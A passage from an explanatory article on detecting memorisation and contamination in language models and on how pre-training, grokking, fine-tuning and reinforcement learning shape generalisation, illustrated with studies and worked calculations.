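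Applying a familiar procedure is also different from recalling a memorised answer. GPT-4 solved 83.4% of four-digit sums in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers in base 10, and GPT-4 probably saw only a small share of them in training, so a well-practised method for base 10 explains its success better than memorised answers do. When Wu and colleagues put 16 solved examples into the prompt, accuracy on two-digit sums in base 9 rose to 88.4%, so GPT-4 could apply the method to another base with help.

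GPT-4 is now an old model. The best recent evidence of how models handle unfamiliar rules is probably GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which would be hard to reach by recalling answers.

### Questions written after training ended

A question written after a model's training has ended cannot be in its training data. Researchers can test a model on such questions if they know when its training data end, so this method also works for commercial models. But it does not control for difficulty, and this year's exam may be harder than last year's.

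One way to check whether the new questions are harder is to give both sets to an older model trained before either appeared. Suppose the suspect model scores 92% on the old questions and 84% on the new ones, while the older model scores 70% and 66%. The new questions then seem to be harder, and difficulty may explain about half of the suspect model's eight-point drop. Zhang and colleagues ran this check on GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, and found hardly any difference between their scores on GSM8K and GSM1k. This is weak evidence that the two sets are equally hard, because these models solve so few of the problems that a difference would hardly show.

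New questions can also resemble old ones, since exam writers reuse ideas. And a new test can end up in training data once it is published. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so models trained since then may have seen it.

### Truncated questions and riddles without a trick

Researchers can also look for contamination by giving a model the first part of a test question and asking for the rest, much as they check for memorised passages. This shows whether the model has memorised the question, but not whether it has memorised the answer or uses it.

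In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) combined this method with altered riddles. They took 30 riddles from the internet and wrote a similar-looking version of each that contains no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times. A hundred people answered six questions each.

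| | Genuine riddles | Twins without a trick | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

The averages over all questions are almost equal despite opposite weaknesses. All nine models did worse on the twins, though the gap was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 91% of all questions right. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to twins, the models had looked for a trick. The results for people make it unlikely that the twins were harder, and support the idea that models fail such questions by treating them as familiar riddles.

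Fascendini and colleagues then gave the models the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Some of these completions may be good guesses, because the riddles are short and many end in a phrase like "How is this possible?"

The models that could complete more riddles also solved more of them, but stronger models might simply be better at both. Among individual riddles, the better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve its twin (the odds ratios were 1.43 and 0.76, where 1 would mean no connection). General ability would have helped with both the riddle and its twin, so this is good evidence that recalling the original led to errors on the twin. However, famous riddles may also be the ones whose form most strongly suggests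 a trick.

The models answered without extended written reasoning, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The experiment therefore shows how models from early 2026 answer when they respond quickly. If they could reason at length in writing first, they might notice more often that the trick is missing.

### Memorised steps within a chain of thought

All these tests check the final answer. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of memorisation in individual tokens of the model's written reasoning. Their method, STIM, requires a model with searchable training text, and they used OLMo 2 13B.

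For each token, they take the 20 candidates to which the model gave the highest probability. They count how often each candidate occurs in the training text together with some part of the context, then calculate the rank correlation between these counts and the model's probabilities. A score near 1 means that the model preferred the candidates that were most common in training. They do this with three kinds of context:

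- Local: the words directly before the token.
- Mid-range: the tokens in the model's earlier working that influenced it most.
- Long-range: the tokens in the question that influenced it most.

In one example, the model had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly wrote that it was "appearing 5 times". The local score for the "5" was 0.81, while its other two scores were 0.24 and 0.03. The model seems to have followed "appearing" with a number that often comes after it in the training text instead of the correct count.

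Li and colleagues applied the method to word problems, formulas, counting and capitalising book titles. They used a second model to find the first wrong step in a solution and GPT-4o to mark the wrong tokens in that step. In the ordinary word problems, the local score was the highest of the three for 67% of wrong tokens. Across the tasks, the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a randomly chosen token. High scores were associated with correct steps in familiar problems but with wrong steps in unusual ones.

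The 67% figure does not mean that memorisation caused two thirds of the errors, because one of the three scores is always the highest, even if all three are low. The figure would be more informative next to the same share for correct tokens. Any good predictor also favours common continuations, so STIM measures how closely a model follows word frequencies, which is broader than memorisation. STIM can help researchers find suspicious steps, but they would need further tests to show that a model recalled them.

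### How large a drop has to be

A score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, so two scores can differ by chance. Suppose a model gets 90% of 200 old questions right and 84% of 200 new ones. For two separate sets of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of questions. The square root is about 3.4 points here, so the interval runs from about −1 to 13 points. These results are compatible with no drop at all, so they do not establish contamination. They do not rule it out either, because they are also compatible with a drop twice as large as the observed one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 90% to 84%, researchers would need about 490 questions in each set.

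They need fewer questions if each new one is an altered version of an old one, because they can then compare results pair by pair. Suppose the same two scores come from 200 pairs. The model gets both versions right in 164 pairs, only the old version in 16, only the new version in 4, and neither in 16. The drop is again 6 points, but the interval now runs from about 2 to 10 points. In most pairs the model is right on both versions or wrong on both, which removes much of the chance variation between questions.

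Researchers disagree about how to analyse the GSM-Symbolic results. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's 50 scores on altered questions with its score on the originals and found a significant difference for most models. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova and colleagues object that this kind of test treats the original score as exact, although it is an estimate from only 100 questions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, but treating both scores as results on 100 separate questions gives an interval for the drop of about −2 to 18 points, which includes zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they do not share those assumptions.

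The lower scores of 21 of 25 models on the altered questions are weaker evidence than they look, because all the models answered versions of the same 100 questions. If the original numbers happened to be slightly easier, almost every model would show a drop. Writing 50 versions of each question also doesn't produce 5,000 independent questions.

The effect of irrelevant clauses is too large to be explained by chance alone. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and even with only 100 questions in each set, the interval for that drop is about 21 to 42 points. The same rough calculation for the riddles, with 30 questions of each kind, gives a gap of 12 to 56 points. With about 1,200 questions in each set, as in the GSM1k study, a drop from 80% to 72% has an interval of about 5 to 11 points. However, the largest drop among dozens of models is likely to be partly due to chance.

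### Other explanations for a drop

A drop in accuracy too large to be chance may still have nothing to do with memorisation, because the altered questions may be harder. When Li and colleagues used larger numbers, decimals or binary numbers in word problems, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6%, but people would find these versions harder too. GSM-Symbolic also has more three-digit results than GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked two models and found that they could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, so harder addition is unlikely to explain much of those models' drop.

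Wording also matters, as the question about donated bread shows. Some of the riddles without a trick turned out to have more than one valid answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the intended answers, but they changed their main analysis to accept other logically valid ones. The models did worse on the twins under either scoring method.

A change that looks trivial to a person can be larger for a model because of tokenisation, which splits text into units called tokens. If a new version replaces "apple" with "yumberry", or 12 with 12,487, the model may process several tokens instead of one. Researchers can check this by choosing replacements with the same number of tokens as the original.

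The prompt and the output limit can also cause a drop in scores. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the standard software for their test stopped models after 256 tokens, before some had finished their working, so they raised the limit to 1,000. If new questions need longer solutions than old ones, a tight limit lowers only the score on the new ones. Researchers should read a sample of the wrong answers to see whether they are unfinished or the software misread them.

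Without a human baseline, it is hard to tell whether a drop is unusual. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not compare the models with pupils, who might also subtract the small kiwis. Wu and colleagues did not test people on their changed rules. They suggest that people could master the rules with enough time, which is plausible for base 9 but would need testing. The riddle experiment is convincing because it also tested people, who found it easy to answer the riddles that the models struggled with.

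The table lists patterns of results and what each supports, assuming that the differences are too large to be chance.

| Pattern of results | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model does better on an old test than on new questions of equal difficulty | Contamination, or training on very similar questions | Whether it stored the answers or practised the type of question |
| The model does equally well on old and new questions | It can solve questions of this kind | Whether it has also memorised the test, especially if both scores are near 100% |
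| The model completes a long stretch of a truncated test question word for word | The question was in its training data | Whether it knows the answer and relies on it |
| The model gives the old answer after a change that makes it wrong | Recall of the answer, or a habit tied to the form of the question | Whether it would succeed if the question were in plain words |
| The model does worse with new numbers, and its wrong answers vary | An unreliable method or harder arithmetic | Whether contamination raised the old score |
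| The model understands a changed rule but fails to apply it | A method tied to the usual rule | Whether solved examples or more written working would help |
| People do worse on the altered questions too | Harder or ambiguous questions | Whether memorisation adds to the drop |
| The drop disappears with a clearer prompt or a higher output limit | A fault in the test | Whether the model has memorised the questions |

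## What next-token prediction pays for

Pre-training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average loss over all tokens. How strongly it reinforces a behaviour therefore depends on how often the behaviour helps and how much it helps each time. For a text of N tokens, the average is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln(pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token at position t. If a behaviour improves the predictions on some of the tokens, the average falls by

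(share of tokens affected) × (mean fall in loss on those tokens)

The table applies this to the invented corpus of duplicated passages and inferences.

| Behaviour | Share of tokens | Fall in loss on those tokens | Fall in average training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising the duplicated passages | 1.0% | from 2.00 to 0.05 | 0.0195 |
| Mastering the inferences | 0.1% | from 3.00 to 0.50 | 0.0025 |

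Mastering the inferences lowers the average training loss by about an eighth as much as memorising the duplicates. The loss falls more on each inference token than on each duplicated token, but there are only a tenth as many inference tokens. If they made up 0.78% of the corpus instead of 0.1%, both would lower the loss equally. On new text, only mastering the inferences helps, still lowering the average loss by 0.0025, but gradient descent uses only the training loss.

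A model can learn both behaviours, and the balance between them shifts during training. Slightly raising the right token's score lowers the loss in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so tokens the model already predicts well have little effect on its parameters. At first, the duplicated passages affect the parameters about nine times as strongly as the inference tokens. Once the model gives the duplicated tokens a probability of 95%, their effect has fallen to about an eighteenth of its initial size and is weaker than that of the inference tokens.

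What a model learns also depends on how easily gradient descent can find it. Gradient descent can memorise a passage in small steps, because a slight improvement on any token lowers the loss. A method with several parts may not lower the loss until all of them work together. The table therefore gives the value of each behaviour once learned, though a model may never learn it.

Models can also reduce their loss a lot by learning partial regularities. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, give the example of a model trained on sums such as 5+3=8. It can learn that an equals sign follows the second number without learning to add. It can also get better at predicting the answer without learning to add. A model that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of 10.8 when predicting the 8. If it learns only that some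 digit comes next, the loss falls to 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Recognising the format therefore gives nearly four fifths of the possible reduction in loss, and the rest requires knowing the sum.

Han and colleagues hypothesize that pre-training leaves models stuck with such surface patterns, even after reinforcement learning. Their supporting training experiment uses the board game Go rather than language.

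### Traces of next-word prediction

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training task to predict where language models would make mistakes. They expected accuracy to depend on how probable a text is, even in tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer and probability should not matter.

One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The most common version online, rot-13, shifts letters by 13 places, and people use it to hide spoilers. The researchers varied how probable the decoded message was. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled the words of the altered sentences. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle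 of dogs a yet climbing own?"

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's results for each of their three predictions. The counting figures come from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a later article by some of the same researchers.

| Prediction | Task | Common or probable case | Rare or improbable case |
|---|---|---|---|
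| Models do better on common tasks | Translating into Pig Latin, usual or rare variant | 42% | 23% |
| Models do better when the answer is probable text | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| | Counting letters, when the answer is 30 or 29 | 97% | 17% |
| Models do better when the input is probable text, but the effect is smaller | Encoding into rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

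The first prediction follows from the share of tokens in the formula above, since a model gets more practice at a common task. For the second, McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In the cipher task, the first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the coded letters, and the second is how probable the message is as ordinary text. If a model decoded perfectly, only the correct message would fit, and its probability would not matter. But suppose the model is slightly unsure of the letters, so that they fit the right word only 9 times as well as a wrong one. If both words are equally common in that position, the right one gets a probability of 90%. If the wrong one is 20 times as common, the odds become 9 to 20 and the right one gets only 31%. The researchers do not claim that models actually carry out this calculation.

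GPT-4's mistakes fit this explanation. It decoded the invented name "Annathon" as the real name "Annabeth". With a shift of 12, which is far rarer online than 13, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is a fluent sentence of similar length.

The 51% and 13% reflect both how well GPT-4 shifts letters and how it guesses likely words. When the message is an ordinary sentence, the model can guess words that it decoded badly, which raises its score. When the message is nonsense, the same guessing lowers its score by replacing correctly decoded words with more plausible ones. The difference between the scores is good evidence that the model favours probable text, but its skill at the cipher could lie anywhere between them.

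A later experiment shows more directly that a model can state the rule correctly and still get the message wrong. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on English and on nonsense words. With a shift of three, the version Julius Caesar is said to have used, it decoded all 25 English messages but only 7 of 25 nonsense ones. In another version of the test, they asked for a table of letter replacements along with the message. All the usable tables were correct, but with a shift of nine, only 2% of the messages were right.

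Musawi and Lu attribute the advantage of English to contamination, because the model may have memorised common words in coded form. A preference for probable answers would also explain much of the decoding result. But it cannot explain why, with a shift of three, GPT-4o also encoded English better than nonsense (64% against 4%), since the correct output looks like gibberish either way. Memorised pairs of words and their coded forms better explain that gap. Nonsense words may also split into more tokens, which would make them harder to process.

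McCoy and colleagues claim that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot solve the harder ones. They mostly used simple prompts and note that asking a model to write out its steps can raise accuracy a lot. Testing a model trained to reason in writing was therefore a natural next step.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the study with o1-preview. The model's accuracy at decoding still depended on how probable the message was, from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Task rarity had a much weaker effect. Earlier models did far better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, but o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

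Scores so close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded the rare shift of 12 less accurately than the common shift of 13, unless the message was very probable. It wrote many more reasoning tokens for the unusual acronyms, although it got almost all of them right. Later training had reduced the effects of next-word prediction but not removed them.

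o1-preview is now two years old, and newer models may decode such messages without trouble. For rare tasks, there is evidence from 2026. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) set models 80 programming problems in five obscure languages, which are 340 to more than 60,000 times rarer than Python on the code-sharing site GitHub. In mainstream languages, models solved all 80 problems, but the best score in the obscure ones was 11.2%. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points.

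Rarity probably doesn't explain all of this difference. The languages are deliberately awkward, and human programmers also take longer to write a sorting program when they have only eight commands. Han and colleagues used one of these languages for much simpler tasks and put its full rules in the prompt. With one solved example, o1 wrote a correct program for printing two letters 71% of the time, while none of the other five models exceeded 3%. But o1 sorted five elements only 1% of the time.

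### Learning to copy a path

A model can fail to learn a task even when it has plenty of examples. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrated this with a simple puzzle on a star-shaped graph, with several separate paths leading out from a central point. The model gets the centre, a goal at the end of one path and a shuffled list of all the connections. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal.

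Suppose point 7 is the centre, one path runs through 12 and 31 to 58, and another runs through 44 and 9 to 26. If the goal is 58, the answer is 7, 12, 31, 58. The only hard part is choosing 12 over 44. One way is to work backwards from the goal, since each point has only one predecessor.

In pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. To predict 31, the model is given 7 and 12 and only has to find the connection that starts at 12. It can predict 58 from 31 in the same way. By copying along the path, the model can predict every step except the first without using the goal.

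Once a model can copy, it has little loss left to reduce. For example, a graph might have five paths of four points each, labelled with numbers from 0 to 99. A model that guesses every label has a loss of ln(100), or 4.61 per token. Once it can copy, its loss is close to zero on three of the four points and ln(5), or 1.61, on the first, where it has to guess among five paths. The average is 0.40, so copying removes 91% of the loss without any planning.

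Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs of the same shape with different labels. They used a small transformer, a pre-trained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different design. The models reached 100% accuracy on the training graphs. On new graphs, they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five.

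To confirm that the models were copying, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first step. The models had learned to follow paths but not to choose one, so in nearly all the settings they followed the path from that step almost perfectly, whether or not it led to the goal.

The models cannot get the first step by copying, so they must have memorised it for the training graphs. Early in training, a model underfits the first step, with a loss of about 1.61 even on the training graphs. By the end, it has memorised the answers and probably overfits, because confident wrong choices on new graphs give a higher loss than an even guess. The same failure to learn the regularity can therefore look like underfitting or overfitting, depending on when someone measures the loss.

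The first step is hard to learn on its own because a partly correct method does not help. To work backwards from the goal, the network must do several lookups in a row, and a mistake in any of them leads to an unrelated point. With ten possible operations for each of five lookups, there would be 100,000 combinations, and only one would give the right first step. Without the other tokens, gradient descent gets no signal that four of the five lookups are correct.

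In the first of two remedies, Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers, so that the model wrote the path from the goal to the centre. Each token then followed from the previous one by a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. The networks could therefore represent a solution and learn it by gradient descent.

The second remedy, teacherless training, replaces the correct earlier steps with identical dummy tokens, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph, the centre and the goal. In most cases, this was so hard that the models could not even fit the training graphs, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and solved new graphs. In an example with GPT-2, accuracy rose first on the later points on the path, which suggests that the model had learned to work backwards from the goal.

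These results show that the failure came from how the models learned, not from too little data or too weak a network. They do not show that next-token prediction prevents planning in general, since real text contains many kinds of problems, some with their reasoning written out in a helpful order. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might similarly learn to resolve plots without learning to plan them, but they did not test this.

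The failure also differs from the slips that add up over a long solution, because here the model goes wrong at the first step. A simple program could work around it by making the model try each first step and keeping the path that ends at the goal, since the models follow a path reliably once they are on it.

### When rules become cheaper than examples

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the star-graph models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes over the data to check whether they would eventually learn a general method, but none did. Neural networks sometimes learn one long after memorising their training data, which researchers call grokking. Accuracy on the training examples reaches 100% early, while accuracy on new ones stays low for a long time and then rises, sometimes to 100%.

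At first sight, grokking is puzzling because a model that gets every training example right seems to have nothing left to learn. But its loss is still slightly above zero, and a higher score for the right answer lowers it further. Developers also often add a penalty on large parameters, called weight decay:

total loss = prediction loss + α · ½ · (sum of the squared parameters)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that a network can fit the same examples with two internal mechanisms, or circuits. One stores the examples and the other computes the answers by a rule. The network learns to store examples first because this is faster. If the rule can produce equally confident answers with smaller parameters, gradient descent can then lower the total loss by strengthening the rule circuit and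 weakening the one that stores examples.

The rule has this advantage only if there are enough examples. Each new example takes more space to store, while a rule that already gives the right answer needs no change.

In their main task, the network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. There are 12,769 possible questions, and storing one answer takes log₂(113), or about 6.8 bits, so storing all of them would take about 87,000 bits. If a rule took 10,000 bits (an invented figure), storing the answers would take fewer bits for up to about 1,470 examples, and the rule would take fewer beyond that. Varma and colleagues measure the size of the parameters instead of bits, but the comparison is the same.

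Researchers tested separately how large a network's parameters must be to memorise answers and to use the rule. To get networks that only memorised, they trained some on random answers, which follow no rule. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger parameters to give equally confident answers, while networks that used the rule did not.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. They trained networks on all the questions until the networks answered every one correctly, then continued training them on a small part of the same data. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on the remaining questions fell almost to zero, which the researchers call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. Near the threshold, a few networks ended up with a mixture of the two mechanisms.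 At least 6 of 200 training runs ended with accuracy well above zero but below 100%.

These successful predictions are strong evidence for the explanation in small networks, but the explanation is incomplete because grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself tends toward efficient solutions. They also point out that a sudden switch requires two clearly separate solutions, one quick to learn and the other efficient. Language models combine many mechanisms that differ in learning speed and efficiency, so they probably improve more gradually.

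The account also helps explain why duplicated passages are so easy to memorise. Storing a passage, such as a software licence, takes about the same capacity whether it appears once or a thousand times in the training data, but it lowers the loss on every copy.

### Rules for combining facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied grokking in two-hop questions, such as when Barack's wife was born. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented single facts and on two-hop facts that follow from them. The model learned the training data after about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on new two-hop questions was at most 9.2% by then, and approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps.

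The amount a model has to store may again be the explanation. In this experiment, there were 7.2 two-hop training facts for each basic fact used to build them. A model that memorises everything has to store 8.2 facts per basic fact. A model that combines facts needs at most two copies of each basic fact, one in the lower layers for the first lookup and one in the upper layers for the second. When the ratio was raised to 18, the model answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was hardly any delay.

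Adding more people and facts at the same ratio did not speed up learning. New people come with new single facts, which a model has to store even if it knows how to combine them. The capacity needed for memorising and the capacity needed for the rule therefore grow together, and neither way of fitting the data gains an advantage. This is compatible with Varma and colleagues' finding that the number of examples was decisive, because in their addition task each new example increases the capacity needed for memorising but not for the rule.

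The rule the model learned had much the same limit as the small two-hop model's rule, described earlier. The researchers had included some facts in training only on their own, and the model could not combine these even after two million steps. Wang and colleagues explain that training did not lead the model to store a second copy of these facts in its upper layers, because that copy would not have lowered the training loss.

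Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two things by some property, and this did work for facts set aside in the same way. That fits their explanation, because the two lookups in a comparison don't depend on each other, so the lower layers can do both without a second copy of the facts.

A model can learn such a rule without grokking. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that models given enough single and combined facts learned to combine them just as well without the long delay. It also reports that a model's accuracy can rise late even when it isn't using the general mechanism. The delay is therefore poor evidence of how a model reaches its answers.

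### When training rewards a behaviour but does not produce it

For at least three reasons, we cannot safely conclude from a model's failure that its training did not reward success. If a chatbot cannot combine two facts, for instance, combining them might still have lowered its loss.

The first is that the behaviour may lower the loss on too few tokens. In the invented corpus, mastering the inferences would reduce the average loss by only 0.0025, so a model may make little progress on them before training ends. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studied a real case, in which small models had to say whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Only some of the training examples included worked steps. The models could learn the task from pre-training alone, but this took many iterations, so someone who tested them early would have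 wrongly concluded that pre-training did not reward the solution.

A behaviour can also be hard for gradient descent to find. In the star-graph puzzle, choosing the right first step would have lowered the loss from the beginning, and the networks could learn a solution when the answers were reversed. But a partly correct method did not lower the loss. Wang and colleagues' model is a milder case because it eventually found the rule, though it would have seemed unable to learn it if tested at 14,000 steps.

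Finally, the network may have too few layers to carry out the behaviour in one pass, no matter how much a correct answer would lower the loss.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that rewarding models only for complete success did not teach them a behaviour they practically never produced, because they almost never received the reward.

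Researchers can often measure how much training rewards a behaviour instead of inferring it from the result. They can estimate what share of the training tokens the behaviour would help to predict, and compare the model's loss on those tokens with a better model's. If the possible gain is substantial, they can look for the obstacle by training for longer, adding examples, changing the order of the answer or letting the model write out its steps. In the star-graph experiments, changing the order was enough to remove the obstacle.

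Sometimes the inference is correct. Wang and colleagues' model never learned to use the held-out facts in a second lookup. Because they had created the training data, they could establish that it contained no example in which using the facts that way would have lowered the loss.

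## What reward-based training changes

Post-training can make a behaviour usual for a model if the behaviour leads to more correct final answers, even if it hardly lowers the next-token loss. The main example is writing out the steps of a calculation. Developers can have the model imitate solutions they have chosen (supervised fine-tuning), which strengthens the tokens in those solutions. They can also let the model try problems and reward correct answers (reinforcement learning), which strengthens the tokens in the model's own successful attempts.

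### One problem under both methods

In the earlier ticket problem, an adult pays 12 euros and a child pays half, so two adults and three children pay 42. For supervised fine-tuning, developers might supply the solution "Two adults pay 24 and three children pay 18, so the total is 42". Training raises the probability of every token in it and gives the word "pay" the same weight as the number 24.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts. Suppose it makes eight and two of them end in 42. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, gives each attempt a weight called its advantage:

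advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the two right attempts get 1.73 and the six wrong ones get −0.58. Training then makes every token in an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

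| Text | Fine-tuning on the solution above | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| "Two adults pay 24", in an attempt that ends in 42 | Strengthened, as part of the solution | Strengthened |
| "Two adults pay 24", in an attempt that ends in 40 | Not used | Weakened, although it is correct |
| A different valid method that ends in 42 | Not used | Strengthened |
| Two errors that cancel out | Not used | Strengthened |
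| A lucky guess of 42 without any working | Not used | Strengthened |

Over many attempts, correct steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so training makes them more likely on balance. But if all eight attempts at a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

In practice, a model's errors can cancel out and leave the final answer correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes, as an example of correct reasoning, a solution that the open model Qwen2.5-7B wrote to a competition problem. In its last calculation, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It also adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, and the model subtracts the second from the first, so its final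 answer of 73 is right. A reward for the answer alone would strengthen both mistakes.

### Why rewards make reasoning longer

Suppose a model writes out its working in only 5% of its answers to problems like the one about tickets. It is right 80% of the time when it does and 10% of the time when it answers at once. Developers collect its correct answers and train it on those. The share of them that contain working is

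(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 30%

If the model learns to match that share, it will write out its working six times as often as before. The table continues the calculation.

| Rounds of training | Answers with working | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 31% |
| 2 | 77% | 64% |
| 3 | 96% | 77% |

Each round of training multiplies the odds that the model writes out its working by eight, because working makes a right answer eight times as likely. If working did not help, the share of answers that include it would stay at 5%. Accuracy rises to 77% even though the model gets no better at answering with working or without it.

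*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* demonstrates this mechanism by training models to decide whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. In one experiment, the strings had 50 digits, and a quarter of the training examples included every intermediate step. After pre-training, the models wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and then got the answer right. The rest of the time they guessed, and were right half the time. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they skipped the steps and scored about 50%, even after more than 12 million examples. Once reinforcement learning began, accuracy quickly rose to 100% and the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50.

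Here written working is right twice as often as guessing, so each round doubles the odds that a model writes out its working. If p is the share of answers with written working, one round raises it to 2p/(1 + p). Half of the guesses begin with the same token as a worked answer. After that token, the probability of continuing with the working is 2p/(1 + p) and the probability of stopping is (1 − p)/(1 + p). Continuing is more probable once p exceeds one third, so the models write out the steps by default before p reaches one half. A model that starts at 5% passes one third in four rounds.

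The researchers attribute the failure in pre-training to too few examples (an estimation error) rather than too small a network (an approximation error). They found the same pattern in five-digit multiplication, where accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% after the switch to reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school problems, only 5% of which included step-by-step working. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned with working in every example. Reinforcement learning soon closed the gap, and accuracy continued to rise.

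In all these experiments, the training data already contained correct worked solutions. The results therefore show how a reward makes a rare behaviour common, but not whether it can produce a new one.

### Changed rules after each kind of training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compares what supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) teach a model by training it under one set of rules and testing it under another. The study used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can process images, with the same starting point and amount of computation for both methods.

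In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers into 24, using each once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Each task had a text-only version and a version with images. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules. For navigation, this is the share of individual steps the model got right.

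| Task | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse on every task and reinforcement learning made it better. The same happened when a task's appearance changed but its rules did not. With cards of a different colour, accuracy was 23.6% before training, 13.7% after fine-tuning and 41.2% after reinforcement learning.

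The first result doesn't establish that the model "memorizes" in Chu and colleagues' sense of generating near-exact copies of training examples, because the scores don't measure copying. A model that kept answering "north" where only "left" and "right" were allowed would also score close to zero. The results show that fine-tuning tied the model to one rule, which is a failure under distribution shift.

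The gains from reinforcement learning in the card game were also small, and they depended on how many checks the model received during practice. A program commented on each attempt, and the model could then revise it. Accuracy under the changed rules rose by 5.99 percentage points with ten checks and by 0.48 with one. Practice at correcting mistakes may therefore account for much of the advantage.

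Reinforcement learning could not replace fine-tuning here. Without fine-tuning, the model rambled and the program could not find an answer to reward. Reinforcement learning also failed to restore performance under the changed rules when it began from a model that had been fine-tuned for too long. Chu and colleagues conclude that it works poorly when it starts from a badly underfitted or badly overfitted model.

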